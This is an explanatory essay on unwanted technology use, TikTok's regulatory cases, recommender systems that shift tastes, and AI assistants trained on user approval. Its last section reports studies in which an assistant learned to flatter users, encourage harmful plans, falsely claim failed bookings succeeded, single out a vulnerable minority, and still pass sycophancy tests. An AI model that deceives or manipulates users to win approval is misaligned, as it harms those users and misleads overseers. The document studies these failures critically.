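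Asking the same person again the next day would provide another opinion, but not a neutral one, because by then the fun is over and the person is still tired. Some evidence does support the planner. Participants who had limits reported losing less sleep and using their phones less mindlessly, and became more likely to think their phones improved their lives. However, neither limits nor payments significantly changed people's reported happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

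### When everyone would rather leave together

A person with perfect self-control can also be stuck with an app she would rather not have if all her friends use it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied this in 2023 with American college students, including 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. They used the pricing method of Becker, DeGroot and Marschak to measure how much users valued their accounts over four weeks.

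Users first said how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts while everyone else stayed. Then they said how much they would need if the researchers had also asked all the other participating students at their university to leave. Finally, they chose between everyone staying and all the participating students leaving, including themselves.

| Average among users | TikTok | Instagram |
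|---|---|---|
| Payment they needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they needed once others had been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| What they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

These answers are consistent if staying off an app is worse for a person when other people use it. The average user would pay $24 for four weeks in which nobody on campus uses TikTok. If that outcome is valued at zero, the present situation is worth −$24 to her, and leaving by herself would be $55 worse, or −$79. She therefore keeps using TikTok, although she would be better off if nobody did. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Students who did not use TikTok would also have paid an average of $65 for others to leave it, which supports the idea that the app makes people who stay away worse off.

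The result is less clear for Instagram, where fewer than half of users would pay for everyone to leave and the median user would need about $10 to accept it. The samples were also selective, since only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users the researchers approached agreed to take part. The mass departure depended on recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university, which never happened, though participants in the Instagram study put the chance at 45% on average.

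The students were also pricing a four-week break during the summer holidays. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without the app, compared with the 60% who would pay for everyone to leave it for a month. Some of them may have liked the idea of a shared break from TikTok without wanting it to disappear. Among Instagram users, 57% preferred a world without Instagram. General hostility to technology does not explain the results, because users of navigation apps would, on average, have to be paid to accept everyone losing them.

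The researchers asked users who preferred a world without the app why they still used it. Fear of missing out was the most common reason, mentioned by 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users. A third of the TikTok users mentioned addiction or poor self-control, compared with 11% of the Instagram users. Social pressure and temptation can also reinforce each other. Allcott and colleagues note in their brief that one person's excessive use may draw in others, who then form habits of their own.

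A removal test on one student would miss the trap, because she would ask for $55 to give up TikTok and seem to love it. Her choice reveals that she prefers using the app to being the only one without it. She may endorse that choice, given what her friends are doing, and still wish they would all stop. A designer need not have engineered this preference, since other users can make leaving harder just by being there. But companies have an incentive to make it harder still. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that the iPhone's green message bubbles, which mark out people who use other phones, may be an example.

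A personal time limit would not help this student, because it would take her offline while her friends stayed online. She needs a commitment that binds the whole group. Allcott and colleagues describe an American pledge called Wait Until 8th, in which parents promise not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, at about age 14. The pledge takes effect only when at least ten families from the same school year have signed.

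### Points for watching TikTok

European regulators have addressed unwanted use through the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. An early case concerned TikTok Lite, a version of the app launched in France and Spain in April 2024. Users earned points for watching and liking videos, following creators and inviting friends. They could exchange these for Amazon vouchers, PayPal gift cards or coins to tip creators (Lacourt, 2024, *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok*).

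TikTok said it offered the rewards only to adults who had verified their age. According to ABC News' *TikTok agrees to withdraw rewards feature after EU raised concerns*, people could earn rewards for up to an hour of videos a day, with a cap of about one euro, then worth about $1.09. If an hour's viewing earned the full euro, TikTok was paying people about $1.09 an hour to watch. In Allcott and colleagues' model, charging people that same hourly rate would have cancelled out temptation. The points also made the app's data harder to interpret, since a user who gets points for liking a video may not like it.

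The Commission opened proceedings over the TikTok Lite Rewards programme on 22 April 2024, and TikTok suspended the rewards within two days. TikTok promised to withdraw them permanently from the EU and not to launch a substitute, and the Commission made both promises legally binding on 5 August. The European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024) shows that the case was based on TikTok's failure to submit the required risk assessment before launching the programme. The Commission was concerned that the rewards might be addictive, especially for minors, but it did not have to show that anybody had watched more than they wanted.

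### The 2026 findings against TikTok

On 6 February 2026 the European Commission went further and preliminarily found that the design of the main TikTok app broke the same law. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) argues that a constant supply of new videos puts users into "autopilot mode". It also accuses TikTok of ignoring signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

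These signs are suggestive, but they are only records of behaviour. A teenager who watches at midnight may be unable to stop, or may be enjoying herself when she should be asleep. The Commission also said TikTok's time-management tools were too easy to dismiss to help people control their use. If so, dismissing a reminder, like extending a limit, shows little about whether the user wants to carry on. The Commission drew on TikTok's internal data, scientific research and interviews with experts, so it may have better evidence than its public summary contains.

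TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The Commission then issued preliminary findings on children's privacy in July and on the "For You" feed on 6 November. In the November findings, it accused TikTok of failing to assess and reduce the risk that the feed leads people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos, including videos about sadness and body image. Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

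The November case comes closer to evidence of unwanted use because users can tell the app what they don't want. TikTok has a "not interested" button, but the Commission found that it did little to reduce how often the feed recommended harmful content. If someone presses the button and keeps getting similar videos, the feed isn't following her stated preference, even if she watches them. The Commission wants TikTok to give explicit preferences more weight and stop relying on viewing time, according to *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026). TikTok called the new findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can respond before the Commission makes a final decision, which could include a fine of up to 6% of its annual revenue.

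## Recommenders: learning a taste and changing it

If a user presses "not interested" on a video and then watches three more like it, she has sent the app conflicting signals. A recommender, the software that selects what each user sees, usually gives more weight to the watching. But the recommender selected those three videos, so her viewing record reflects its selections as well as her tastes. Those selections may also change what she likes.

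### How a slight preference fills a feed

A recommender shows a user some items, she watches or skips them, and the software updates its estimate of her tastes before choosing the next batch. This feedback loop can greatly change her feed even if her tastes never change. Suppose she watches 60% of the cooking videos she sees and 50% of the travel videos. Each day the app fills her feed in proportion to what she watched the day before, so the ratio of cooking to travel videos grows by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 a day. If the feed starts half and half, cooking makes up 71% of it after five days and 86% after ten.

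Her viewing history now looks like a growing passion for cooking, though she likes travel videos as much as ever. The app could check by showing her equal numbers of both for a day. If she still watches 60% of the cooking videos and 50% of the travel videos, only her feed has changed. If she watches 75% and 30%, her tastes have probably changed too, but showing that the recommender changed them would require a comparison group with a different feed.

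In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated the feedback loop between a recommender and its users, using the records of about 1,000 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music site Last.fm. Each simulated user took an item from the recommender's list with a fixed probability and otherwise chose independently. The researchers retrained the recommender on these choices and repeated the process. At the end, users who relied more on recommendations tended to have consumed a wider variety of items. Yet within each run, variety fell over time with every recommender tested.

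Recommenders may not have caused all of the narrowing over time. Relying more on recommendations mainly changed how varied users' choices were overall, not how they narrowed. When simulated users chose for themselves, 40% of the items they considered were, by assumption, drawn from their past choices, which could also narrow what they consumed.

David Holtz and colleagues reported in 2020 that personalised podcast recommendations on Spotify increased listening by about 29% but made each person's listening about 12% less varied. This shows that recommendations can narrow what people consume, but not that people came to like fewer things.

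### An impulsive self and a deliberate one

A recommender can also misjudge a user with stable tastes if she watches some videos on impulse. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare the recommender to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing that a guest has emptied it, although the guest may have hoped he would take it away.

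In their model, each user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item and, if it appeals, goes straight on to the next. The deliberate self decides whether to open the app, and whether to leave it whenever an item doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. The deliberate self's preferences are taken to be the user's real ones.

Let v be the average value of an item to the deliberate self while she is still interested, and W the value of spending the same time elsewhere. She remains interested after each item with probability q. An item hooks the impulsive self with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness.

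On average she watches 1/(1 − q) items before she has had enough. Impulse then keeps her watching for another p/(1 − p) items, which are worth nothing to her and cost her W each. This gives

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, she does not open the app. The table shows what happens with v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9 as the company makes its videos more moreish.

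| Moreishness, p | Items per session | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0, because she has quit |

The company sees the user's sessions grow by half before she suddenly leaves. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness (how much the content makes a user want more) varies, the level that produces the longest sessions always gives the user no net value.

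Longer sessions can also mean better videos. If p stays at zero and q rises to about 0.93, her sessions again average 14 items, but they are worth 7 to her instead of 1. The company can't distinguish these cases by session length. Moreish videos may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v = 1.5 + 0.4p. As p rises from 0 to 0.5, the value of a session rises from 5 to 6, but by p = 0.8 it has fallen to 4.2. Session length increases throughout, so the company can't use it to tell when to stop raising p.

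The company in this model wants its users to be happy, and goes wrong only because it treats longer sessions as evidence of happiness. Better intentions would not solve the problem without better data. The model assumes that the deliberate self is right, as Allcott and colleagues' definition of a self-control problem does. It also assumes that people quit as soon as an app stops being worthwhile, but someone with a strong habit, or whose friends all use the app, might stay.

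### Asking Twitter's users

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether a feed that ranks posts by predicted engagement shows people what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now X. For each person they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the two sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

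The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the recent ones, in standard deviations.

| Participants' judgement | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's happiness after reading | +0.12 |
| Wanting more such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
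| Wanting more such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site, so by that measure they preferred it. But when asked, users said they liked it only slightly better overall and liked its political tweets less.

This supports only part of Brown's claim that feeds built on engagement signals pull people away from what they endorse. If that happened with all tweets, users should have rated the ranked ones worse overall, but they rated them slightly better. The claim fits political tweets better, where anger seems to attract attention that people would rather not give. But some participants may have enjoyed the angry tweets and been reluctant to say so.

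The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets they said they most wanted. It contained less anger and partisan hostility than Twitter's ranking, mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's political opponents stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side.

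The study captured each feed at a single moment, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The recommender also had some influence on the comparison feed, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them.

### Switching a feed on and off

Accounts that people follow because of a ranked feed can still affect them after the feed is turned off. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned active American users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one increased users' engagement and made some of their political views more conservative, but switching the other way had no comparable effect.

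The researchers' explanation is that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards. A removal test alone would have suggested that the ranking had no influence on political views, when it had already changed them. This may also help explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which Milli and colleagues describe, found that changing the ranking did not significantly affect hostility between political camps.

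Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder posts on X without the company's help. For ten days before the 2024 American election, they showed some people fewer posts expressing hostility to political opponents or contempt for democracy, and showed others more. Seeing fewer of these posts warmed people's feelings towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more cooled them by about the same amount.

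Both experiments found that ranking can change people's attitudes. They are weaker evidence that it changes their tastes, because someone can become more conservative without enjoying conservative posts more. To measure taste, the researchers would have had to show both groups the same posts at the end and ask which they liked.

### False ratings

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues showed people the same television programme along with a rating that a recommender had supposedly predicted they would give it. The researchers had invented some of these ratings and produced others by raising or lowering real predictions. Viewers who saw higher predictions rated the programme higher after watching it. In another of their experiments, ratings rose and fell roughly in proportion to the size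 of the false adjustment.

This is more direct evidence of changed valuation than viewing time, since everyone had seen the same programme. Arbitrary numbers often affect estimates, but this effect depended on how reliable people thought the recommender was, which suggests that the prediction affected more than the number they wrote down.

The same team later found that random recommendations changed what participants would pay for digital songs (*Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay*, 2018). Altered recommendations still had an effect when participants had to listen to a sample before naming a price, so ignorance of the song does not fully explain it. Neither set of experiments shows that the change lasts. Researchers could test this by asking the same people to rate the programme again a month later without showing them a prediction.

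A recommender also looks more accurate than it is when its false predictions influence users' ratings. Suppose a viewer would have given a film three stars, but the app predicts four, and seeing the prediction raises her rating by a third of a star (an invented figure). She gives the film 3.33 stars, and the company records an error of 0.67 instead of 1. It then trains the recommender on her inflated rating. To avoid overstating accuracy, a company could hide the predictions from a random sample of users and measure accuracy using only their ratings.

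### When changing a taste pays

A company can gain if its users' tastes become easier to satisfy. Suppose a user watches 40% of the jazz videos in her feed and 25% of the celebrity gossip, but would watch 70% of the gossip after 20 days of seeing little else. If the app shows her ten videos a day for 100 days, an all-jazz feed gets 400 views. An all-gossip feed gets 50 views in the first 20 days and 560 in the remaining 80, for a total of 610.

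A recommender that maximises today's views would choose jazz. One that maximises views over 100 days would choose gossip, if it had learned from other users how tastes change. This can happen without anyone at the company planning it. Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call it user tampering. A similar incentive can arise when developers train AI assistants on users' approval.

Companies have increasingly used reinforcement learning to choose recommendations for long-term engagement. This method trains software by trial and error to maximise its total reward over time. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues point out that this creates an incentive to change users' tastes. They add that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice. Recommenders that optimise only for the next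 click lack this incentive, but they can still change tastes as a side effect.

### Estimating a shift before it happens

Carroll and colleagues propose a way to predict how a new recommender would change users' tastes before a company releases it. They call these changes induced preference shifts.

The method assumes that the better an item matches a user's current tastes, the more likely she is to pick it. The researchers train a neural network on past recommendations and choices to estimate how tastes develop. They use this network to simulate, one choice at a time, what would happen to the same users under the new recommender.

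To judge the result, they need something to compare it with. They use two baselines, the tastes the user started with and the tastes she would have developed under a recommender that picked items at random. The new recommender's score for an item x is then

x · u(now) + a × x · u(start) + b × x · u(random)

Each u is a list of numbers describing her tastes, and x · u is how much she would value the item if she had those tastes. The weights a and b set how much the baselines count. In the experiments, all three terms counted equally.

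Suppose a feed full of gossip has led a user to value a gossip video at 5. She would have valued it at 1 with her original tastes and at 1.5 after a random feed, so the video's score is the sum, 7.5. If the feed had left her tastes alone, she would value a cooking video at 3 in all three cases, for a score of 9. The company would do better to give her a taste for gossip if only her current tastes counted (5 against 3), but it does better to show her cooking when the two baselines are included.

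Carroll and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users. The table shows total scores when the researchers used the true rules for how these users' tastes changed.

| Recommender | By current tastes | By original tastes | By tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with the two baselines | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

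The recommender that maximised long-term engagement led users to like items that they would, on average, have disliked under either baseline. Adding the baselines prevented this but reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but a company funded by advertising might disagree.

A real company would not know the true rules. When the researchers used their trained network instead, it still ranked the long-term recommenders correctly, but it overestimated the combined score of the one without baselines, giving 7.2 when the true figure was 3.4. A company that relied on such an estimate could approve a recommender that changed its users far more than the company realised.

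The simulated users drifted towards tastes that were convenient to have, following a rule adapted from economic theory. The researchers designed the simulation so that a recommender would score better by changing users' tastes. The results therefore show that a recommender can learn to change tastes and that the method can detect this under favourable conditions, but they are not evidence that any platform's recommender does so.

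### No baseline is neutral

Both of Carroll and colleagues' baselines are open to objection. A user's original tastes are just the first ones the company measured, and earlier feeds may have shaped them. A recommender that tried to preserve them would also discourage her from outgrowing any of them. It would have counted Ellie House, the journalist who recognised that she was bisexual partly through streaming recommendations, as departing from her baseline.

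A random feed has problems too. It draws on whatever people have uploaded, and much of that exists because the platform's ranking rewards it. If 90% of the videos are gossip, about 90% of a random feed will be gossip. The feed would also be so dull that many people would leave, and those who stayed might discover little about what they like. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, even a random feed moved users' tastes away from where they had started.

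Carroll and colleagues' ideal baseline is how someone's tastes would develop if she could see everything available and fully control how they changed. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so they offer the random feed as an approximation. They accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes.

The objection does not make the method useless, because any measurement of influence compares one situation with another. It means distance from a baseline measures how much a recommender has changed someone, not whether the change was bad. A company could compare its feed with several alternatives, such as a random feed, a chronological one and one the user assembled herself. If her tastes end up far from where all of these would have taken them, the recommender deserves investigation. If they end up far from where only one would have taken them, people will first have to argue about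 which comparison matters.

A trial with real users would be more convincing than a simulation. A platform could randomly assign new users to different feeds for three months, then show everyone the same selection of videos and ask what they thought of each. Differences in their answers would show how the feeds had affected tastes, provided few people dropped out.

### Users who train their feeds

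People who know that an app tracks their behaviour may change it. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Sarah Cen and colleagues had people listen to songs on a music player built for the experiment. Participants told that the recommender relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as often as participants told that it relied mainly on listening time. Nearly half said they tried to influence recommendations outside the experiment, and some ignored things they liked so that the app would not show them too many.

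Users with unusual tastes have the most reason to do this, because recommenders make mistakes about everyone but tend to favour majority tastes when uncertain. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) analyses a recommender designed only to satisfy users but with imperfect information about their tastes.

Suppose that out of 1,000 users, 100 prefer videos about trains and 900 prefer football, and that clicks indicate each person's taste correctly 80% of the time. Of the 260 users who look like train fans, 80 really are and 180 are football fans. Football is therefore the more likely taste for each of the 260, so the recommender shows nobody a video about trains.

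Minority content can exceed the minority's share of users even when errors are equally likely in both directions, although Haupt states a general theorem that it never can. If clicks are right 95% of the time, 140 of the 1,000 users look like train fans, and 95 of them are. The recommender does best by showing trains to all 140, or 14% of users, although only 10% prefer them. The first calculation still shows how a recommender designed to serve users' preferences can fail a minority completely while its data are mostly right.

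A train fan in this position might avoid even football videos she would enjoy, in case the app classified her as a football fan. Her viewing record would then exaggerate her preference for trains over football. If she did the same during the equal-exposure test for changes in taste, its results would also be misleading. Researchers could check for this behaviour by truthfully telling some users that nothing they watch that day will affect their future feed, and seeing whether they watch different things.

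### Alternatives to clicks

Companies can ask people what they want, through surveys or buttons for seeing less of something, but few people use either, so they provide little data. Ranking by stated preference can also filter out political opponents, as the Twitter study found. Milli and colleagues describe an earlier method that counts engagement only to the extent that it agrees with and predicts stated preferences. If people who view recipes for a long time usually say they want them, but people who view gossip for a long time usually say they don't, a minute spent on gossip should count for less.

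This method uses a small number of answers to interpret a large number of clicks, so its results depend on who answers. If the people who answer are fussier than average, the company will apply their standards to everybody. The relationship between clicks and answers may also change once the recommender relies on it, because creators will make videos that produce the patterns the recommender rewards.

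Another approach, by Arpit Agarwal and colleagues (2024), uses the times when people return to a platform to estimate whether its recommendations served their considered preferences. This could work if, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the deliberate self decides whether to open the app. Someone with good alternatives on some evenings should then return less often as the app's value to her falls, even if her sessions are getting longer.

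Return visits are also a flawed signal. Streaks, notifications and friends bring people back to apps they do not value. The signal is slow and vague, since a person who sees 300 videos in a week and then returns has given one response to all 300. A recommender that optimises for visits months from now also has the same incentive to change tastes as any other that maximises long-term engagement.

Neither approach can detect an induced preference shift by itself. A user who has acquired a taste for gossip will say she wants it and will come back for more. The company would still need to compare her with users who had a different feed.

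### The "not interested" button

The European Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok concern a feedback loop of this kind. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* (6 November 2026) explains that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. When someone repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss, the software "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest", according to the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026).

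The Commission also says the "not interested" button may fail to change the feed because the software ranks videos for users "based on viewing time, over their choice to see less" of some content. Martin reports that officials told journalists the button stops working after a while and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the ranking favours the impulsive self over the deliberate one. Some users may have meant only that one video was dull, though this would not explain why the button works at first and then stops.

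According to Martin, investigators obtained internal documents, studied about 20,000 videos, and consulted mental-health professionals and specialists in system design. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules because they were concerned about repetition. They are keeping their testing methods secret to prevent platforms from gaming them, so outsiders cannot yet check how badly the button performs. TikTok says it gives users "direct and intuitive control over their content experience".

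Researchers could run a test with four groups of automated accounts, all starting with the same simulated interest in weight-loss videos. Two groups would press "not interested" and two would not. In each pair, one group would watch the videos to the end and the other would skip them. If pressing the button changed recommendations only for accounts that also skipped the videos, viewing time would be overriding the button. Automated accounts have no tastes, so the test could not show whether anyone's preferences had changed.

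TikTok's own figures do not resolve this either. According to Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, TikTok acknowledges in its 2025 risk report that repeated viewing of permitted videos can affect well-being. The company says its software avoids recommending a series of similar videos on such themes. But to support its rating of the remaining risk, it cites removals of videos that break its rules, which do not measure how often people see permitted ones in succession. It also measures its user controls by how many people use them, not by what happens to their feeds afterwards.

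TikTok may have had better evidence. According to an internal review that Bloomberg reported and Martin describes, the company withheld changes meant to reduce repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of users. The comparison could show whether the changes worked, but it left those users without the protection. One of them was a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. The comparison can't establish what caused his death, but the case shows why researchers should not withhold a safeguard from vulnerable people just to get a cleaner measurement.

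The Commission wants an end to ranking by viewing time, controls that are easier to find, and regular tests of the recommender. Its proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement to recommend content to children. Because of the word "solely", a platform might comply by giving a survey answer a very small weight. A stricter rule could require companies to show that when a child asks to see less of something, the feed shows less of it a month later.

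## AI assistants trained on user approval

An AI assistant writes each reply, whereas a feed can only choose among existing videos. The assistant's developer can therefore adjust the tone, wording and advice to whatever users approve of. If a user asks whether she was right to shout at her sister, she will probably rate "yes" higher than "no", whichever is the better advice.

### How approval gets into training

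Developers first train a language model, the software behind an assistant, on an enormous amount of writing to predict text. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) outlines the usual next steps. People compare replies, and the developer trains a second model, called a preference model, to predict which reply they would prefer. The preference model scores the assistant's practice replies, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more common. Developers now also use examples generated from written principles, but human feedback remains central.

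Most of this feedback used to come from paid raters. Companies increasingly want to use their customers' reactions instead, because a thumbs-up is free and replies that users like may keep them using the product (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*).

Retention can also affect an assistant after training. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* describes testing new versions on a small number of users before general release. The company looks at their ratings, their choices between pairs of replies, and how they use the product. If the company favours versions that people use more, it will select for whatever brings them back, even if nobody trained the model for that purpose.

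"Reward" here means both the score a reply receives in training and the pleasant reply itself, which gives the user a reason to return, as a streak does. Unlike a streak counter, which looks the same to everyone, an assistant can adapt its praise to the person reading it.

An assistant, like a recommender, can earn higher scores either by meeting a user's existing standards or by changing those standards so that she approves of replies she would once have marked down.

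### Which preferences should judge the change?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems. She asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. It is unclear which request the assistant should follow. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might avoid the problem by easing her health worries until she was happy eating burgers. She would then be truly satisfied, but the Alice who made the first request would be horrified.

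Most training methods assume that a person has fixed preferences. Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption. Let θ be a person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and let R_θ(a) be how good she would, in that state, judge an action a to be. If the assistant's actions can change θ, the same action can have several values, so an instruction to maximise R is incomplete until somebody decides which θ to use.

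Suppose a new writer shows an assistant her drafts for two months (the numbers here are invented). At first she values a month of candid criticism at 6 and a month of flattery at 4. If the assistant is candid in the first month, those values stay the same. If it flatters her, she comes to depend on praise, and in the second month she values flattery at 10 and criticism at 1.

| Preferences used as the judge | Candid in both months | Flattering in both months |
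|---|---|---|
| Those she has at the time | 6 + 6 = 12 | 4 + 10 = 14 |
| Those she starts with | 6 + 6 = 12 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Those she ends with | 6 + 6 = 12 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

Flattery is best judged by the user's preferences at the time or by those she ends with, while candour is best judged by those she starts with. A mixture of the two is never best. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, because no plan is best by every set of preferences the person might have.

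The same numbers as in the writer's case can describe a change that many people would welcome. Suppose a piano student values a month of pop songs at 6 and a month of Bach at 4, and that a month of Bach would lead her to value Bach at 10 and pop at 1. Many people would be glad that her teacher started her on Bach, even though she first preferred pop. Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematical structure of a case may not settle which influence is legitimate. To distinguish the two cases, we have to know how each change came about and whether the new preference responds to anything good in the drafts or the music.

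A system that keeps serving the first preferences it learned can also trap people. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want to if he came to believe them. A system that learned his preferences after that change would keep him believing, and would pull him back if he began to lose interest. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

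Stopping the assistant from planning ahead is not a reliable remedy, because the assistant could still change users' tastes as a side effect, as can happen with a recommender that optimises only for the next click. This would happen if the writer had valued a month of flattery at 7 from the start. Planning further ahead can even help when influencing users eventually lowers the system's reward, as when clickbait drives them away.

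Carroll and colleagues also propose a stricter rule, under which an assistant may influence someone only if she would be at least as well off as without the assistant, judged by every set of preferences she could come to have. In Bob's case, the only behaviour that passes is leaving him alone. They compare eight objectives, including one based on how preferences would develop without the system (which raises the same doubts about neutral baselines as a random feed does). All eight either encourage influence that people may not want or are so cautious that the system can do very little.

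Ordinary training on ratings comes closest to using the preferences a person ends up with. A rater judges a reply after reading it, so the reply counts as good even if she likes it because it is flattering or because its faults are hidden.

### Training on simulated users

To test what training on approval can produce, Williams and colleagues further trained a small language model, which its developer had already trained to behave safely, to win good ratings from users simulated by other language models. The settings included therapy-like conversations, travel bookings and questions about politics.

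Within a few rounds of training, the assistant learned to encourage users in harmful plans when they wanted encouragement, and to agree strongly with their politics. When a booking failed, it often claimed the booking had gone through. The simulated users tended to give bad ratings when it mentioned an error, and they could not see the error themselves.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then reduced the share of users who rewarded harmful replies to 2%. The assistant learned to recognise these users from information about them and behaved properly with almost everyone else. A company that looked only at average ratings could easily miss this. In a hypothetical case where harmful replies raised approval from 60% to 90% among 2% of users, overall approval would rise by 0.6 percentage points, which would look like a modest improvement.

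Mixing in more safety training and using another model to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

The researchers built the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the results don't measure how many real people would reward it. They do show that a model can learn during training to find and exploit a small minority of users without anybody intending it.

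### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, but withdrew the update within days after users complained that the model was fawning. OpenAI had trained the new version with an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, had together weakened the influence of its main reward signal.

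According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers told OpenAI before the release that the model seemed slightly "off". But the company had asked them to focus on tone and style without mentioning sycophancy, and the users who tried the new version had rated it well. OpenAI trusted the users' ratings and released it.

The good ratings and the complaints may both have been sincere. People can enjoy a compliment the first time and be tired of it by the twentieth. A rating of one reply records only the reaction to that reply. The complaints may also have come from different people than the high ratings did. Without ratings from the same people over several weeks, we cannot tell how much each explanation contributed.

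In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admits that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promises to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help if people tire of flattery, but not with the writer who came to depend on it, because by the second month she is more satisfied than she would have been with candour.

### Advice about a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how agreeable advice affects people who receive it. They first compared 11 language models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and their responses supported the writer 51% of the time. The study used models available in 2025, and newer ones may behave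 differently.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit readers had blamed in a dispute, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the readers. In the third, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with an assistant for eight rounds.

| Effect of agreeable replies, compared with critical ones | Imagined disputes | Real quarrels |
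|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% and 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | 28% and 21% lower | 10% lower |

Even so, participants rated the agreeable replies as better, by about 9% in the experiment on real quarrels. They also trusted the agreeable assistant more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Training on these ratings would therefore make the assistant more agreeable and its users less willing to apologise.

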